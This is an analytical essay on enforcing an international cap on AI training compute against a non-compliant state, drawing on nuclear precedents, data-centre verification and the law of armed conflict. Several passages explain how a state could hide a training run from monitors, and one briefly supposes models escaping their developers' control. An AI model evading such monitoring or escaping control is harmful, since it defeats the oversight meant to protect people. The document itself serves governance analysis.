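North Korea had more to hide than Iraq did in its last years of obstruction. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992, when it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite pictures also showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste.

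In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, which breached its agreement with the agency because the agreement provided for special inspections. In March it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal in June. The Security Council only called on North Korea to comply.

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded reactor fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the facilities at Yongbyon. William Perry, the US defence secretary, did not recommend the strike, because he thought it would probably lead to war. Military planners expected such a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties.

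Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June, and that October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant, and inspectors monitored the freeze. In return the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bombs. The deal also postponed the special inspection for years. It collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

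Both Iraq and North Korea obstructed inspectors, and the refusals alone would not have shown which of them would soon have a bomb. The case against North Korea was stronger because inspectors had taken samples there before it refused them access. The coalition has never been inside R's data centre, so it has no similar evidence to check R's account against. Even with good evidence, the United States decided against striking North Korea because the likely consequences were too severe. The deal it made instead stopped plutonium production for eight years but did not prevent North Korea from getting a bomb.

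### What outsiders can see of a data centre

R could hardly hide 100,000 H100 chips in one place. A server with eight of them can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the site would need around 140 megawatts with cooling, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph its construction, transformers and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. Epoch AI, a research organisation, already uses satellite pictures and public permits to estimate the power of large data centres. Sales and customs records can show where the chips went. Scher and colleagues consider such tracking practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and the most advanced models need thousands of them.

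Power and heat show how hard the chips are working but not what they are computing. Training a model and running one for users involve much the same arithmetic. A large training run may be recognisable from the site's power demand, which jumps up and down as thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. Demand from ordinary users changes more slowly over the day. But data centres can smooth out the jumps with batteries or dummy calculations to protect the grid, and R could do the same to hide a run. Some training also consists largely of having a model attempt tasks and learn from the results, which looks even more like ordinary use from outside.

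Inspectors could learn far more on site. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* suggests installing tamper-proof cameras, sensors inside the building and monitoring devices on the chips, and repeating some of the declared work elsewhere to check that the operator has described it truthfully. Inspectors could also limit how fast chips exchange data, which would hamper large training runs more than ordinary use.

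*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check how states use AI chips. Three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually let states verify an agreement, but much of the technology still needs to be built or tested. The hardware methods would also require R's cooperation. If R refused, the coalition would have to rely mainly on people, such as an engineer willing to talk.

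Outsiders can tell that a data centre is off much more easily than they can tell what it is computing. The draft requires members to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Even if R refused to admit inspectors, it might agree to a pause that satellites could confirm. The check would be rough, because satellites could miss the small amount of heat from a few hundred chips left running.

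### Seven hours

If its H100s reached 40 per cent of their top speed of 990 trillion operations a second, R's data centre would perform

100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second.

This is slightly more cautious than the 50 per cent that Scher and colleagues assume. At 50 per cent, R would pass the cap in under six hours.

| Amount of training | FLOP | Time with all of R's chips |
|---|---|---|
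| Level at which members must report a run | 10²² | About 4 minutes |
| Limit on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | About 42 minutes |
| Limit on any training run | 10²⁴ | About 7 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | About 28 hours |
| 100 times the limit | 10²⁶ | About 29 days |
| 1,000 times the limit | 10²⁷ | About 290 days |

Even a member of the coalition could exceed the training limit before inspectors arrived. Once a majority of the agreement's executive council approves an inspection, the draft gives the state 24 hours to open the suspected site. In that time, a data centre like R's could do more than three times the permitted training. Officials may watch the site while they wait and search people and vehicles leaving it, but someone could still send a finished model out over the internet.

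R could also reach the limit in a month with about 1,000 chips, one per cent of its total, while the rest served ordinary customers. That would change the site's power demand by about one per cent, which outsiders would probably not notice.

The coalition has a much better chance of detecting a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take R 290 days. In that time engineers may talk, satellites can collect months of pictures and diplomats can negotiate. But R could cut the time to a month by acquiring a million chips. Nobody knows whether the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP or well below it, so a coalition that waited for runs it could detect might miss a dangerous one.

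### What evidence would be enough

The coalition needs no proof to stop selling chips to R, but it would have to show a breach before taking countermeasures, and an actual or imminent armed attack before using force in self-defence.

Suppose shipping records and photographs show that R has put its chips in one building, and power readings show them working near full capacity for weeks. This would be evidence that R is training a large model, which R might not deny, but not that the model is dangerous. To show danger, the coalition would need evidence from inside the project, such as test results in which the model had escaped its restrictions, or warnings that R's managers had ignored. Traces of the model on computers in other countries would be better still, because investigators could examine them without R's permission.

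Inside sources can mislead. The American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from an Iraqi engineer known as Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. In 2011 he admitted making the story up. The draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which is fair given the risks they take but also gives some of them a reason to exaggerate. The coalition should look for documents or code that others can check, and make sure that several reports do not all come from one person.

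The draft itself requires much less proof, because its members presume that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence. If they also treated R's refusal as proof that it had exceeded the limits, they could launch an airstrike without learning anything about the model.

### Who should judge it

The draft requires a vote to order an inspection but lets a member bomb a data centre without one. It would make more sense to require outside judgement for the airstrike too, because a government that fears R will tend to read weak evidence as strong. In early 2003 the inspectors in Iraq were closer to the truth than the American and British governments, which had already committed themselves publicly.

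The coalition could set up a standing panel of engineers and intelligence specialists, including some from non-member countries, to assess the evidence and publish how confident they were in it. The panel would not decide whether to use force. R might even admit the panel's experts. Albania had fiercely opposed the British minesweeping, but its officials attended the tests that the Court's experts ran on the coast.

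Intelligence services would hesitate to show such a panel their sources. But if they withhold them, other governments have to take their conclusions on trust. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, showed the Security Council satellite pictures and played intercepted conversations as evidence that Iraq had banned weapons. Most of the other members could not check his sources, and much of what he told them was wrong.

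A panel would also need weeks to do its work, so the coalition would have to bring it the evidence while R was still buying chips.

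## Where the comparison with earlier cases fails

Even with good evidence about R's project, the coalition would be arguing from precedents about reactors, missiles and slave ships. AI differs from all of these, mostly in ways that weaken the coalition's case.

### The promise R never made

Iraq and Iran had both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) before they were bombed, so their attackers could allege that they were violating it. R has made no such commitment, so no state can accuse it of breaking one. This matters more for countermeasures than for force, because a treaty violation would not have justified force anyway.

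The treaty also gave Iraq some protection. In resolution 487, the Security Council called the raid on Osirak a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspections, a system Iraq had accepted. R has accepted no inspections, so it cannot ask for sympathy on that ground.

India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they resemble R more closely than Iraq or Iran do. After both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Security Council condemned the tests and called on them to stop their weapons programmes, and the United States imposed sanctions. No government bombed their nuclear sites in response, and the United States lifted most of the sanctions in 2001. These cases are a precedent for pressuring a state that has promised nothing, but not for attacking it.

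For R to be comparable to Iran, the coalition would first need a written commitment from R. It would then need proof that R had broken it, such as chips that R had left out of its declaration.

### Small states and nuclear powers

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed their nuclear sites, so they are reasonable comparisons for the small R of version one but poor ones for the nuclear-armed R of version two.

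*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's intrusive monitoring has applied mostly to regional powers. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Barnett (2026) is more hopeful in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But both governments had agreed to those inspections, and both kept thousands of nuclear weapons. A cap on AI would require a great power to stop developing a technology it may consider decisive.

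| | R is a small state | R is a nuclear power with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria | The Cuban missile crisis, which ended in a bargain |
| Worst likely response to a strike | Conventional or cyber attacks, perhaps with allies | Nuclear war |
| Chip supply | R has to import its chips | The United States designs most AI chips, and China has its own industry |
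| Effect of stopping R | Small, if larger developers carry on | Large, if R is the United States or China |

The coalition could therefore most easily stop the state whose project probably matters least. That changes if the United States and China have both joined the coalition and stopped their own projects, because a small R with 100,000 chips might then be the leading developer. Barnett thinks a few uncooperative states might be manageable in that case through diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force.

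No precedent covers version two. The United States and China could begin to create one by letting each other's inspectors into a few large data centres. This would at least show that a nuclear-armed state can accept such visits.

### A coalition that keeps its own AI

Britain banned the slave trade for its own subjects before it tried to stop anyone else, but the coalition might ask R to give up more than its own members do. Under the rules Barnett describes, governments would ban large new training runs but let people keep using existing models, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous.

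Some of those models were trained with far more computing than the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though it labels both figures speculative. If these estimates are roughly right, coalition members could keep using models trained with about 66 and 500 times as much computing as R was allowed. R could reasonably complain that the cap protected its rivals' lead.

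The NPT is unequal too, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons. But the other members accepted this when they joined, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, whereas R has not agreed to any such exchange.

This inequality weakens the argument that an unlawful strike would be legitimate, because that argument depends on persuading other governments that the coalition is acting for everyone. If members were still training new models above the cap, they would also have to explain why only R's training was too dangerous to allow. The inequality doesn't make a chip embargo unlawful, because a state can stop selling chips whatever its own record.

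A coalition could admit that it meant to develop advanced AI itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an "International Monopoly", in which a single organisation controls the most advanced systems. Many scholars and officials wanted something similar for atomic energy in the 1940s. An AI monopoly of this kind would need less invasive monitoring than a worldwide cap, but it might erode national sovereignty. They distinguish it from hegemony, in which one developer gets too far ahead for anyone to catch up. R would have trouble seeing the difference unless it helped run the organisation.

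The coalition could answer much of this complaint by opening its own data centres to the inspectors it wanted to send to R and giving R access to its models. If it refused inspection at home, it would be open to the same criticism as Israel in 1981, which had refused the inspections that Iraq accepted.

### Copies of a model

When Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq had no second reactor like it. Iran may have moved its enriched uranium before the 2025 strikes, but could not have copied it. R could both move and copy a trained model.

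Barnett explains that bombing comes too late once training is over, because developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train an advanced model but only a few to run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also puts many copies of a model on different chips and saves versions along the way. Even a government that deleted every copy would have no reliable way to prove it.

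R could also recover by using somebody else's model. Developers of open-weight models publish files that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the coalition bombed R's data centre and the lag stayed at four months, R could download a model about four months later that was as good as the best closed models had been on the day of the attack.

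Other measurements give a longer delay. *How far behind are open models* puts it at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, and 4 to 6 months on public tests, which developers may have trained their models to pass. For cyber skills, the British government's AI Security Institute found a delay of 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported 6 to 7 months in October. These delays are too short for a strike on a country that is catching up to achieve much.

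But the gap applies to a world in which developers keep training and publishing new models. If China, where many of the leading open models come from, joined the coalition and stopped their release, R would have only the older ones. R also could not download a superintelligence if nobody had trained one. A strike could still delay R if it was ahead of everyone else and had not finished building one.

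The coalition would need proof that no usable copy of the model existed elsewhere before it could treat R's data centre like a reactor. An engineer might say that none did, but Barnett doubts that even tamper-proof logs could prove this, because the developer might extract the model from the hardware without leaving a record.

### How better methods wear down a limit

Physics largely determines how much enriched uranium a bomb needs. Researchers know of no similar minimum for AI, and they keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. A fixed cap on computing therefore permits more capable models every year.

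Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10²⁷ FLOP today, a thousand times the cap. If that requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will reach the cap after log(1,000) ÷ log(*r*) years. It would have to fall only a little further, 4,000-fold in all, before someone could meet it in a year with 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside monitored facilities. At half their top speed, those chips perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

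| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until the task fits under the cap | Years until 16 chips could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 6 times | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Researchers disagree about which row is most accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a yearly fall by a factor of 2 to 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the usual estimate as a factor of about 3, based on models up to 2023. For models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates a factor of 16 from the median of its results and about 60 from a weighted average. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

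The range is so wide partly because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used, so researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that careless use of its method could produce a rate of more than 200 million (5¹²) a year.

It is also unclear whether the efficiency gains would continue under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations that work better in larger training runs, one of which was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. As Epoch AI explains, the experiments compared a modern transformer with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds generally, a limit on computing would also slow the efficiency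 gains that make the limit less effective.

That would help the coalition, but the evidence is weak. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolated from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch thinks much of the progress came from better training data, which a cap would not restrict. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities using about 3 per cent of the computing. R could try the same with any open model it had downloaded.

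Barnett concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the limit and restrict some AI research, which makes the coalition's legal task harder. Even at the slow rate, with efficiency tripling each year, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds annually to keep pace, and states are unlikely to develop a customary rule around a number that changes so fast. R could also fairly ask who would choose next year's figure. A body that R helped to run could measure the rate each year. If efficiency only doubled annually under the limit, the original figure might last a decade.

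### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone that landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires, according to the American news site The Intercept.

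People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) adds that the outages in the two countries affected payments, transport and logistics. Amazon's UAE sites were still not working normally on 11 March. By then American and Israeli forces had bombed at least two data centres in Tehran, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026).

Iranian state television said the drone attacks were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Iran was not trying to limit AI, so its attacks are no precedent for enforcing a cap. But the attacks led lawyers to examine when a state may bomb a data centre, and their answers apply to R.

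The law of armed conflict binds both sides in a war, whoever started it, so the coalition would have to obey it even if the UN Charter allowed the strike. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that an attacker may target a data centre only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The attacker must check this beforehand and, if in doubt, must normally treat the building as civilian.

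Nobody has shown publicly that the Amazon centres were doing military work. Klonowska and Schmitt think the strikes were unlawful if the centres had no current or planned military use, but say too little is known for a firm judgment. Moffet and Travers call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes.

These rules create a serious problem for a coalition that fears an accident. If a company in R is training a model to sell, it is not contributing to military action, however dangerous the model may be. Its data centre would be a civilian object, and bombing it would be unlawful even if the coalition had a right to use force against R. An enrichment plant making material for bombs is much easier to classify as a military target.

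The coalition would have a better argument if R's army planned to use the model, because a site's planned use helps determine whether it can lawfully be attacked. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting law professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that a data centre could be a lawful target while it was training a model for use in military operations. Having trained such a model in the past would not be enough.

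Even a lawful target has to pass the test of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how to apply this to a data centre with both military and civilian customers. Just Security describes two views:

- The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military target, so damage to the civilian servers inside does not count.
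- The International Committee of the Red Cross counts that damage.

On either view, an attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building, such as those of patients whose hospital loses a critical service. Mere inconvenience, such as temporarily losing access to a bank account, does not count. Moffet and Travers argue that a bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building, and that the law therefore generally prohibits bombing such a building.

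Osirak was unfinished and supplied nobody with power, whereas R's data centre might be running hospital software as well as training models. If it only trained models, bombing it would disrupt few people's lives. The coalition would therefore need to know who used the site. Buzatu explains that outsiders can't easily find this out, because cloud companies move work between sites and keep their systems closed for security. R's customer records would help, as would a public statement by R that the site was only for training.

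### A disputed danger

When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it did not have to prove what a nuclear bomb could do. Governments disagreed about whether Iraq would build one and use it. With R, experts also disagree about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe at all.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control of it. They would rather make society more resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who may build AI. If they are right, R is doing ordinary industrial research, and a strike would kill people for nothing.

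The forecast of an uncontrollable superintelligence often relies on AI improving itself. According to Epoch AI, whether this self-improvement would accelerate depends on how much further progress AI researchers get from additional research effort. If the returns are above a threshold of 1, each improvement could speed up the next, but if they are below it, progress would taper off. Existing estimates fall on both sides.

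Supporters of enforcement reply that when the possible loss is large enough, even a small probability justifies action. Suppose R's project has a probability *p* of killing all 8 billion people, and a strike would remove a share *q* of that danger. If the strike itself would cause *C* deaths on average, it saves more lives than it costs when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*q* × 8 billion).

Suppose *q* is 10 per cent, because R may have copies of its model and other countries may build something similar. In version one, a strike that killed 1,000 people would be worthwhile if *p* were above about one in 800,000. In version two, a strike with a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 500 million people would cause 25 million deaths on average, so *p* would have to exceed about 3 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how much the required value of *p* depends on the target.

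Even a confident sceptic might hesitate to put the danger below one in 800,000. But the coalition could not prove that the danger from its own laboratories was below that level, so the same calculation would entitle R to bomb them. In version two, the required probability is within the range that experts dispute. The calculation also assumes that a strike reduces the danger. If R rebuilt in secret and took fewer precautions, *q* could be negative, and no value of *p* would justify the attack.

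The argument from extreme stakes is much stronger for precautions that harm few people than for bombing, because a small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify such precautions. Barnett uses the argument mainly to support tracking chips, monitoring laboratories and diplomacy. He recommends acting before the evidence is in, since there may be no clear warning before it is too late.

Nuclear tests made the power of the bomb hard to deny. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an experiment, reproducible by scientists outside the coalition, in which models like R's repeatedly escaped their developers' control. Barnett cautions that current tests often miss important capabilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

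### What the chip supply changes

The coalition does have one large advantage over earlier enforcers, because R would have much more trouble replacing what it lost. Iraq could turn from reactors to enriching uranium, and slave traders who lost a ship could buy another in many ports. Very few factories can make the chips R would need. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, according to Barnett, so R could not soon build an industry of its own.

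This advantage will shrink if chips keep spreading, through smuggling or lawful sales to smaller countries, and if better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Barnett says it is much easier to track new chips than to find ones that companies have already sold. He recommends that governments identify existing stockpiles and require that new chips work only if they report their location. Without such records, the coalition could refuse to sell R more chips and still not know how many R already had.
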